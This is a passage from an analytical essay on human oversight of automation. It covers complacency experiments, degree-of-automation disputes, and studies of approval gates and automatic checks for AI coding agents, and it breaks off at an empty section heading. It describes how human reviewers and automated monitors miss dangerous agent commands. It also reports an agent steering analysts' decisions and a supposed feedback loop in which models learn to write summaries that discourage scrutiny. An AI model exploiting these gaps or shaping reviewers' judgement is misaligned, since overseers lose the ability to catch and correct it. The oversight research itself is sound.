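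If the lists covered nearly all serious failures through several releases and changes in use, people would have good reason to trust later releases of that kind of system from the start. If investigators kept finding important failures that nobody had listed, more tests of the same kind would not be enough. Investigators could also record how many conditions each failure required, to find out whether Kuhn and colleagues' result holds for AI agents.

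This would require developers to disclose both their failures and the amount of use behind them. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that even conventional software engineering had collected little of this evidence. For example, nobody recorded how often a property engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

A model's predictions cannot establish that a system will fail catastrophically only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli explain that an experiment can show a reliability model is wrong when failures are common, but no feasible experiment can show it is right when they are extremely rare. A developer who claims such a low failure rate has to rely on other grounds, such as a design simple enough for experts to analyse completely or a separate safeguard that limits the harm. Without either, years without an accident can lend the claim some support, but only after people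 have been exposed to the risk.

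## Whether people watch reliable automation too little

Testing misses the rarest failures, so somebody has to notice them when the system is in use. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on how well people do this, and most have found that people are bad at noticing failures when the machine is usually right. Critics accept many of these results but object to the word "complacency". They argue that a person who seldom checks a reliable machine may be using limited attention well, and that investigators call this a failing only after something has gone wrong.

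The disagreement matters because each view suggests a different remedy. Better training or stricter supervision might help if operators look less often than they should. But if they look about as often as is sensible and still miss failures, someone has to change the machine or the job.

### Experiments on missed failures

In the experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sometimes the routine missed a malfunction, and the person was supposed to catch it.

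For some participants the routine's reliability was constant, and it handled either 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) or 9 of every 16 (56.25 per cent). For others it switched between these levels every ten minutes. A large difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Participants with the constant routine caught about 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the varying routine caught 82 per cent.

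The people with the more reliable machine may therefore have had the worse result overall:

| Reliability of the routine | Malfunctions it handled | Malfunctions handled by the routine or the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and high | 87.5% | about 92% |
| Varying | 72% on average | about 95% |
| Constant and low | 56% | about 71% |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the averages and assumes that both constant groups caught 33 per cent. It shows that an improvement in the machine can disappear if the person responds by looking less, though this doesn't mean that designers should make machines worse.

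When participants had only the gauges to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the machine was. They could evidently see the gauges and knew what to look for. Boredom doesn't explain the result well either, since the people with the least to do performed best. In *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested whether the gauges had been too far from the manual tasks by moving them to the centre of the screen. Their 12 participants still did poorly when reliability was constant.

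An automated routine that misses one malfunction in eight would be unacceptable in an aircraft. *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once in a session. Only about half the participants who had other tasks noticed the failure. They were less likely to notice it in the last ten minutes of the half-hour session than in the first ten, so the vigilance decrement probably contributed.

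Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, also tested whether people would notice a single failure, this time over three sessions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system. They also did worse on displays that took more mental effort to check. Bailey's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), seems to describe the same research and adds that performance on the more demanding displays kept declining with experience.

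This is the closest the experiments come to showing complacency with complex systems, since the systems that were hardest to check were also the ones people checked least well. But the participants were not necessarily careless. A display that is harder to read takes more attention each time, so someone dividing their attention sensibly might also look at it less.

Bailey and Scerbo found that trust rose and monitoring fell as reliability increased. The rise in trust may have caused the fall in monitoring, but reliability could also have affected each separately. In the slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens warns against using trust as a measure of reliance because the correlation between them is often low. For instance, people will use a machine they distrust if they are busy or their employer insists.

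Experiments with a single failure are realistic but yield little data, since each participant gives only one result, noticing the failure or missing it. If 20 out of 40 people notice, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent. Such a result is enough to show that many people miss these failures, but not to estimate how much worse they would do if the machine became ten times more reliable.

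### Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that automation complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it in the studies they reviewed.

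Complacency and automation bias may be overlapping results of where people direct their attention. A person who relies on a machine to raise the alarm may fail to act when it stays silent, as the Royal Majesty's officers did. A person who relies on its advice may act on a false alarm, as the Patriot crews did. In both cases, the person has not checked the machine against other information, or has looked at that information without taking it in.

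In their model, this develops from an inclination to rely on automation, which is stronger in some people than in others and increases with a heavy workload or a consistently reliable machine. As the inclination grows, people check less. Nothing bad happens as long as the machine works, so they learn that the checks were unnecessary. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, but a reliable machine rarely fails. The model fits the 1993 results only in part. People whose machine alternated between high and low reliability kept catching its failures, but people whose machine was constantly unreliable caught far fewer, even though it failed often.

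In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied expert air traffic controllers using a tool that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the tool failed to warn of a conflict, controllers were more likely to miss it than when they worked without the tool. Recordings of where they looked showed that those who missed the conflict had looked less at the radar display. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes a different experiment in which a third of the pilots kept using automation throughout its failure. This looks more like misplaced trust than a shortage of attention.

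Researchers have also tried to identify people who are prone to complacency. In one study that MITRE reviewed, 40 undergraduates filled in questionnaires and then monitored an automated system while tracking a target and managing fuel. Those who scored high on a complacency scale did worse at monitoring, but they also did worse at tracking. If they had neglected the automated task to concentrate on the manual ones, their tracking should have been at least as good as everyone else's. Complacency scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses of attention and memory, so the scale may partly measure absent-mindedness.

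If people stop checking because they never find anything wrong, one remedy is to give them back some of the work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, returned the automated task to participants for a time and then automated it again. Monitoring improved both when a model determined the timing of the switch and when the person's own performance did. With this remedy, people must do some of the work that automation was meant to save them, and it works only for tasks that a person can still do by hand.

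### The objection to the word "complacency"

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argue that missing a failure does not prove that anyone was complacent. People with several things to watch have to divide their time between them. They are complacent only if they check the machine less often than the best strategy requires, and even someone who follows that strategy will miss some failures. Researchers therefore cannot call participants complacent unless they have worked out what the best strategy is.

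A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a machine fails at random λ times an hour, each failure costs C dollars an hour until someone notices it, and each look costs k dollars' worth of attention. If the operator looks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is therefore

k/T + λCT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2k/λC). With a look costing $1, one failure every 1,000 hours and a loss of $2,000 an hour, the operator should look once an hour. If the machine becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval grows to ten hours.

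Suppose some faults do their damage within ten minutes. An operator who checks the machine once an hour will catch about one in six of these in time, and one who checks every ten hours will catch one in 60. After an accident, an investigator would find that nobody had checked the machine for hours, and might well call that complacent.

Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a commentary on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". They thought the fault might lie in the system's design. This is a fair warning to investigators, but measuring how often people check the automation doesn't require blaming anyone.

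Sidney Dekker, who had already defended the crew of the Royal Majesty, went further with Erik Hollnagel in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They called complacency a folk model, an everyday idea that sounds like an explanation but isn't one. They argued that people who use the term replace it with another label, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, instead of breaking it down into something measurable. Saying that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent therefore adds little to saying that they missed it. Nobody can prove such an idea wrong, and people easily stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for.

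Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), defending related concepts that Dekker and his co-authors had attacked in the same way. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiological signs and questionnaires, and can use them to make falsifiable predictions. They also insisted that such concepts are distinct from performance. For complacency, this means that a person can check a machine too seldom for years without harm if the machine happens not to fail.

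The idea of complacency can be tested, contrary to what the critics claim. If reliability alone caused complacency, participants in the 1993 experiment should have missed failures even when monitoring the gauges was their only task. They didn't, and researchers narrowed the claim to people who have other tasks to do at the same time. The critics have a stronger case about accident reports, where investigators often infer from the accident itself that the crew was complacent.

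They were also right that the idea lacked a good theory. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* says that experiments had given a good understanding of when complacency occurs, but that there was no strong psychological theory to go with it. To fill that gap, it offers a computer simulation of how people perform under automation. Parasuraman and Manzey's model is another attempt, and it explains why an automated system's good record should lead people to check it less.

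Two pieces of work address Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard. One of them, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, sets out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. According to the model, people should look equally often whether the automation is more or less reliable. This can happen, for example, when a look has so small a downside compared with a missed failure that it is worthwhile in either case. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less well than the others by the model's measure.

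In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a simulated process plant where a computer diagnosed faults. They knew which readings a person had to check to confirm each diagnosis, so they could count the ones participants skipped. Participants generally checked fewer than they needed to. Those who had seen the computer make mistakes during training checked more, but still not enough. This is complacency by Moray and Inagaki's own definition, at least if confirming every diagnosis was worth the effort.

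Dekker and Hollnagel (2024) still object, in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, that researchers in this field treat people as unreliable parts whose variability should be removed by training, procedures and automation. They describe anaesthetists who had to rearrange a new monitor's display before each operation to follow rapid changes in a patient's blood pressure. The designers had not foreseen this need, and the system worked because its users adapted it. This is a good reason to let operators improvise. It is also consistent with the monitoring experiments, because people who are good at working around problems they have noticed can still be poor at noticing rare ones.

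### When a check is worth making

Suppose a check costs $10 and prevents a $50,000 loss if the machine has failed. If the machine fails once in 10,000 runs, the expected loss per run is 0.0001 × $50,000 = $5, so the check isn't worth making. An operator who skips it is making a sensible decision, even on a run when the machine fails. The check becomes worth making when the failure rate exceeds $10 / $50,000, or one in 5,000.

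This defence of the operator requires someone to know the failure rate. If the only evidence is 1,000 runs without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.003 by the rule of three. The expected loss could then be $150 a run, 15 times the cost of the check.

That is a cautious upper limit, and an operator might reasonably prefer an average estimate. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior opinion puts the chance that the next run fails at 1/(n + 2) after n clean ones. After 1,000 clean runs the expected loss on this estimate is about $50, which still justifies the check:

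| Clean runs so far | Expected loss per run, cautious limit | Expected loss per run, average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,500 | $490 |
| 1,000 | $150 | $50 |
| 5,000 | $30 | $10 |
| 15,000 | $10 | $3 |

The operator therefore needs between 5,000 and 15,000 runs without a failure before the record alone justifies skipping a $10 check. Other evidence can greatly reduce that number. If the same machine has worked for years in a thousand other plants under similar conditions, an operator who has seen only 100 runs can rely on that experience too.

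The record is also weaker evidence if people have already stopped checking. Suppose an operator checks the first 100 runs, skips the next 900, and would notice only one in five failures in the unchecked runs. Those 900 runs then provide about as much evidence as 180 checked ones. The cautious limit becomes 3/280, or about 0.011, and the expected loss is more than $500 a run. An operator who counts all 1,000 runs as clean will think the machine is several times safer than the evidence supports.

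The Royal Majesty's officers had used GPS for about three and a half years, or at most 31,000 hours. Even if it had never failed in that time, its failure rate could have been about one in 10,000 hours. The grounding cost about $7 million, so a cautious estimate of the expected loss is about $700 an hour. Comparing the GPS position with Loran-C took about a minute. The officers could not have known the exact cost in advance, but the comparison would have been worth making even if a grounding cost a tenth as much. They checked less often than was sensible, so they were complacent by the critics' own standard.

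Complexity makes the failure rate harder to know, which strengthens the case for checking, but it also makes a check less likely to find the failure. If the expected loss is $150 and a check catches only one failure in 20, the check saves $7.50 on average, which is less than the $10 it costs. An operator who stops making such checks is not complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense, because checking more would achieve little. The failure can still happen, though, so the system's owner needs a better check or a way to limit the damage.

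People could also save effort by checking more when the machine is likely to make mistakes. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, says that people often do this with systems they know to be imperfect, but doubts that they do it well, because they are poor judges of how well they understand a situation. She cites an analysis of 37 studies that found little correlation between people's ratings of their awareness and objective measures of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported greater complacency. Both could be true at different times, since a driver with free hands can look around more but may also stop paying attention. Endsley thinks AI makes the problem worse, because its workings are opaque and a system that keeps learning can change without its users noticing.

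### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Wickens and others use "degree of automation" to mean how much of a job the machine takes over. A machine can direct a person's attention, interpret the situation, recommend an action or carry it out. The degree is higher when the machine helps at a later one of these stages or leaves the person less choice within a stage. An alarm that draws attention to a gauge has a low degree of automation, while an autopilot has a high one.

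In the "lumberjack" effect, a higher degree of automation improves results and reduces workload while the machine works, but makes people respond worse when it fails. Wickens compares this to felling a tree, because a taller tree falls harder. With more automation, people watch the process less, so they notice the failure later. They also understand less of what the machine was doing, so they may intervene in the wrong way.

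Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse after the automation failed. The harm seemed most likely to appear when the machine went from helping people interpret information to helping them choose an action. A designer who accepts this finding might let a machine diagnose a fault but leave the person to decide how to respond.

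The analysis summarised the results by statistical significance, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. Laboratory tasks are also much simpler than control-room work, and participants may have had only hours to learn them.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea with licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator and did not find the predicted pattern, as they report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They concluded that designers should not assume that results from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex workplaces. Professional operators might plausibly cope better because they have years of training and work in crews.

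Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They argued that the experiment had used an unsuitable kind of automation, had not measured routine performance and had assessed the operators' awareness badly. They also said that the operators' own ratings supported the effect, and that the experiment might have had too few participants to detect it.

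To illustrate the objection about numbers, suppose a higher degree of automation raised the share of crews that missed a failure from 20 to 50 per cent. An experiment with ten crews in each condition would probably not find a statistically significant difference, even though the effect would be large. Three of the four people who wrote the reply had also worked on the original analysis, so they had an interest in defending it, but their criticisms are specific enough for others to check. The nuclear study is a good reason to doubt that the effect is the same everywhere, but it is not strong evidence that professional operators are immune to it.

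Much like Wickens, Endsley argues that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had struggled to understand or work with the automation. These accidents show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not whether more automation makes it more common. Establishing that would require comparing flights on more and less automated aircraft, and counting the accidents that automation prevented.

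Designers may be able to avoid some of the trade-off by showing operators what the machine is doing. For example, a display can include the raw data behind a recommendation or an estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be correct. Wickens reports that 12 of 15 studies found that this transparency made automation failures less harmful, and that none found that it made them more harmful. He recommends keeping such displays simple, since an operator with a heavy workload has little time to read explanations. The operator must also be likely to see the information at the right moment. The Royal Majesty's receiver displayed its status, but in small letters in another room.

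### Evidence that could settle the dispute

To find out whether people check reliable automation too seldom, researchers would have to decide, before anything fails, how often people should check it. They would need to tell participants the penalty for missing a failure, give them the same performance record a real operator would have, and work out the best schedule of checks from that information. They could then track what participants looked at during long periods without failures. If experienced operators consistently checked less often than the schedule required, even when they stood to lose money by it, critics could no longer dismiss complacency as just a label. If operators came close to the schedule and checked more when the stakes rose or conditions became unfamiliar, Moray and Inagaki would be largely right.

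Resolving the dispute over the degree of automation will require larger experiments with professionals. Nuclear and airline crews already train in simulators, so several companies could give their crews the same unexpected failure under different degrees of automation and combine the results. Researchers on both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a higher degree of automation and how to measure performance before and after the failure. Otherwise, another negative result would probably restart the argument about whether the test was fair.

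Owners could also collect evidence at work by planting harmless failures. Airport X-ray machines similarly insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and record whether the screener spots them. But in Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment, people who had seen the computer make mistakes checked it more, so frequent planted failures could improve the attention that owners want to measure. The detection rate would then overestimate how often people catch failures in similar systems without planted ones.

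## What happens when the system waits for a person

Planted failures can also show whether people at an approval gate examine the action or just click "approve". Coding agents are a good place to test this because they may ask a developer for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on these requests with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the displayed text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester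 approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

Just 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic check, a program that reviews each action in place of the user. The check blocked 937 of them (89 per cent), and did no worse late in a session. The published totals show how much the two overlapped:

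| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They would have refused about 16 if they and the check had missed commands independently. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to recognise too, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better than these testers, who saw a long run of harmless ones.

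A catch rate this low also makes a gate worth much less. If a reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions justifies spending $500 on each check, one who catches 13.6 per cent justifies $136, and one who catches 5 per cent justifies $50.

The company was testing its own product and had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic check the default for many customers. The testers also had nothing at stake, and a developer guarding a live database might well take more care. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, both of which should have made them more likely to refuse. With so many people, chance could plausibly have moved the overall rate only between about 12 and 16 per cent. A bigger problem is that the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a useless check that blocked everything would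 have scored 100 per cent.

The decline during a session looks like fatigue, but it could also be sensible learning. After 50 harmless requests in a row, an observer who began with no opinion about how often requests are harmful would estimate about a one in 52 chance that the next one is. Testers who had answered 50 requests may also have been quick and careless from the start, unless the experimenters chose at random when the harmful request appeared. These explanations call for different remedies, since a rest would help a tired reviewer but not one with good reason to expect another harmless request.

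Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions where people had approved the actions and 2.4 per cent of those where the automatic check was on. This supports the experiment's findings but is weaker evidence, because an AI model graded the harm and users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who relied on the check may have been doing different work.

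### Actions and plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. The company takes the high approval rate for single actions as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

The approval rate is poor evidence of that by itself. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them. Users who refuse 3 per cent turn down 30 in every 1,000 and may still approve the dangerous one. The experiment is more informative because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous. If users refuse dangerous commands as rarely as the testers did, an approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. A command with a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous before approval would still have about a one in 1,100 chance afterwards.

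The contrast with plans may mean that it is better for users to review a plan than single commands. A plan describes what the agent would do, so users can compare it with what they wanted, and they see it while they are still thinking about the task. A single command can be hard to understand, and its danger may depend on the commands before and after it.

But people reject plans for many reasons. A developer may want a different software library or a simpler design. Rejecting a plan causes little disruption before the work has started and can improve the result, whereas refusing a command interrupts work that the user wants done. So the 39 per cent shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in the middle of a long one.

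### Trust moves to the checker

Automatic checks also miss dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the company's check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases. A user who turns on such a check no longer relies on the agent to act safely every time, but does rely on the check to stop it when it doesn't. That reliance needs the same kind of support as trust in any other automated system, including a record from similar work and reason to think someone would notice its failures.

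The second condition is harder to meet. Users see the actions that the check blocks, and each block gives them a reason to trust the check more. They may not learn about an action it should have blocked until they find the damage. Users who have stopped reading the agent's commands are also unlikely to discover such mistakes by accident, so they depend heavily on whoever tests the check. The tester is mainly the company that also makes the agent, although it hired outside firms for some of the tests.

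The check can still be the better choice. In the experiment, it let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers let through 86 per cent. An agent under the check could therefore attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before the same number got through. People will probably use up some of that margin by giving their agents more to do. Anthropic promotes the check partly because it lets agents run for hours, and says that business customers who use it complete about 25 per cent more code changes. If the test resembles real work, an increase of that size would use up only a small part of the margin.

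The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible, but it leaves them with the rarest and hardest reviews, after months when they may have reviewed little else. Bainbridge described the same arrangement in process plants.

Many users had loosened the approval requirements before the company did. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of the agent's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Without an automatic check, these users would have had hardly any check on the agent.

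Waiting also slows the work. Inc. Russia reports that, in a study of Anthropic's own staff, the company's AI spent 80 per cent of session time waiting for a person to respond. Without any waiting, the same work would take a fifth of the time. That is an upper limit on the saving, since some of the waiting is for new instructions, and people presumably do other things in the meantime. Making a system wait longer also does not give its operator more time to read its output, and the study estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce.

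### What experienced users do

The same company had reached a more hopeful view of its users in February. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

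Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In the company's view, experienced users have replaced a tiring form of supervision with a more selective one. It interprets the figures as evidence of active monitoring and warns regulators against requiring people to approve every action.

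The other reading is that experienced users supervise less. The company acknowledges in a footnote that they may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes more cautiously that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even experienced users leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. People who approve each step can also intervene by refusing one, so a count of interruptions alone cannot show whether people intervene more often overall.

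People seem to have interrupted the agent mostly to get the work done, though some of their corrections may have prevented damage. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Other people had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they needed. An AI model sorted the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

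The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the report appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent untrustworthy had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number. The February data record what users did but not what they failed to notice, so they fit both readings. The August experiment measured what people failed to notice, but its testers may have had little of this experience.

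Agents can also decide when to wait. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses could be more useful than routine requests because the person has a real question to answer, but they depend on the agent recognising that it is unsure. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 35 per cent of cases, and an agent that explains the choices can also influence which one the person picks.

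### Experts with time to decide

That influence can be very large. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code to study a fictional advisory programme for farms, then recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts had to make four technical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, and each decision had two defensible answers. A coin flip, which the analysts didn't know about, determined which answer the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that answer.

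The analysts chose the answer the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In an analysis the researchers call exploratory, the coin flips alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The agent's direct attempts to sway the final recommendation had less effect. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 54 per cent of analysts backed expansion when the agent leaned towards it and 36 per cent when it leaned the other way, a difference that could be due to chance.

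Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the usual assumption that experts keep the important decisions when they hand work to an agent. The agent waited for the analysts to decide, so they formally kept those decisions, but they mostly answered with the agent's own opinion. They were qualified, nobody was rushing them through a queue of requests, and the median analyst spent 65 minutes on the task.

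Taking an assistant's honest advice is reasonable when two answers are equally defensible, so this was not necessarily bad judgement. The trial cannot show that the analysts would have done better alone. Of the eleven others who chose to work without an agent, six made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one, but the eleven had less experience on average, so the comparison is unreliable. The trial does show that a person's signature on a decision may add very little independent judgement.

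The analysts' own accounts did not reveal this. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. This is a problem for comprehension audits, in which a team has to explain its work to outside examiners. People who have absorbed an agent's argument may explain it very well, so the examiners would see that the team understood the decision but not that nobody had considered it independently.

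### Helping people to look

Mitchell and colleagues accept that a pause is not enough and list ways to help people use it. One is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's answer. This should prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer, and it gives others a record to check later.

The trial with analysts offers some indirect evidence. Mediafax reports that analysts who had already expressed a preference switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent favoured the other option, and in 6 per cent when it agreed with them. They kept their choice in 40 per cent of the cases where the agent disagreed, which is more independence than the 86 per cent figure suggests. But people who state a preference early may be more confident than others, and even they usually switched when the agent disagreed. People might stick to a written commitment more than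 to a passing remark. A written commitment would also show how often the machine changed someone's mind, which the analysts' explanations afterwards did not.

Cognitive forcing is a broader term for designs that make people think before they accept a machine's advice, for example by delaying the advice or letting them decide whether to see it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such designs reduced overreliance on AI, but that users disliked them. Mitchell and colleagues recognise this tension between satisfying users and keeping them attentive. It matters in practice because many Claude Code users had already switched off a much simpler request for permission. An employer can require an unpopular safeguard, but then has to make sure that staff don't find a quick way through it.

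Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers' attention by planting known mistakes in an agent's output, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Ten planted errors, one each working day for two weeks, would be enough for a rough judgement. A reviewer who normally catches half of errors would find at least four of the ten about 83 per cent of the time, while one who catches 15 per cent would do so only 5 per cent of the time.

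Rotation and enforced breaks are meant to reduce reviewers' fatigue, but the August experiment suggests a limit to what they can achieve. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, and changing reviewers every few dozen requests removed it, the refusal rate would stay at about 17 per cent, so reviewers would still approve five out of six dangerous commands. Rotation may do more in jobs where people start out attentive.

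Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions looks more promising than finding fresher reviewers. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API appeared irreversible. The estimate is uncertain because an AI model judged each action separately, and a series of reversible actions can add up to something nobody can undo. People currently seem to be less involved in harder tasks. In the same data, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones.

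The remaining proposals concern the reviewer's job. Mitchell and colleagues want the person who approves an agent's work not to benefit from its approval, and they want employers to drop productivity targets that penalise careful reading. They also suggest recording how long people take over each review, since someone who takes no longer over complicated work than over simple work has probably stopped reading closely. They admit that people change their behaviour to suit whatever employers measure, and a reviewer could learn to leave the window open for a minute before clicking. They also admit that recording review times is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

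Mitchell and colleagues have not tested these measures together. They are right that no single measure is likely to be enough, but each one takes some of the reviewer's time. An employer who adopted them all might find it cheaper to have a person do the original task.

### Whether reviewers keep the skill

All these aids assume that a reviewer who looks closely at a mistake will recognise it. That may become less true as people do less of the work themselves. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported that after clinics introduced an AI system to help find growths, doctors working without it found them in a smaller share of examinations than before.

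This study is more relevant here than most research on overreliance because it concerns how professionals performed without the machine. It was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the decline. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also different from judging whether a command will delete the wrong files. The result makes it plausible that reviewers of AI agents will lose skill, but it doesn't show how much or how quickly.

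Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They are also concerned about beginners, who may never acquire the skill if an agent does the work from the start. This practice directly reduces output, and employers will find it hardest to justify when the agents are working well. It also has to cover the skill that reviewers need. A programmer who writes code by hand every Friday will stay good at writing code, but may get little practice at finding the flaw in several thousand lines that somebody else wrote.

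### The objections to supporting reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues summarise their own argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". They answer three objections to it.

One objection is that the effects on people's thinking are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The same reply cites users' own accounts of losing concentration, and early evidence of weaker connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. The distinction between results and actions is sound. The other evidence is weaker, since brain connectivity during essay writing does not measure how well someone catches mistakes. The February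 data on Claude Code show that users adapt in some way, but not that they become better at noticing danger.

Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem by giving clearer explanations and fuller records of what the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that people rarely study explanations in detail, that explanations can be wrong, and that a good one may make people trust the machine too much. The trial with analysts supports this, since the agent's arguments were honest and well informed, and the analysts adopted both the arguments and the conclusions. No display will help a reviewer who has been approving requests all day. The objection is harder to answer when the tool replaces the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues would use automatic checks only for properties that don't require judgement. But deciding whether a command is dangerous seems to require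 judgement, and Anthropic's check did far better at it than the testers.

Mitchell and colleagues answer a last objection, that developers will eventually align AI systems with people's wishes so reliably that nobody will need to watch them. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that users want conflicting things, so no agent can suit them all perfectly. They add that developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, the models may learn to produce smooth summaries that discourage close reading. They describe this feedback loop as a possibility and have no evidence that it has happened. The worry is reasonable when people approve most of the dangerous commands they see. Developers could reduce the risk by comparing approvals with an independent check of the same work before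 training on them.

### Testing the gates against each other

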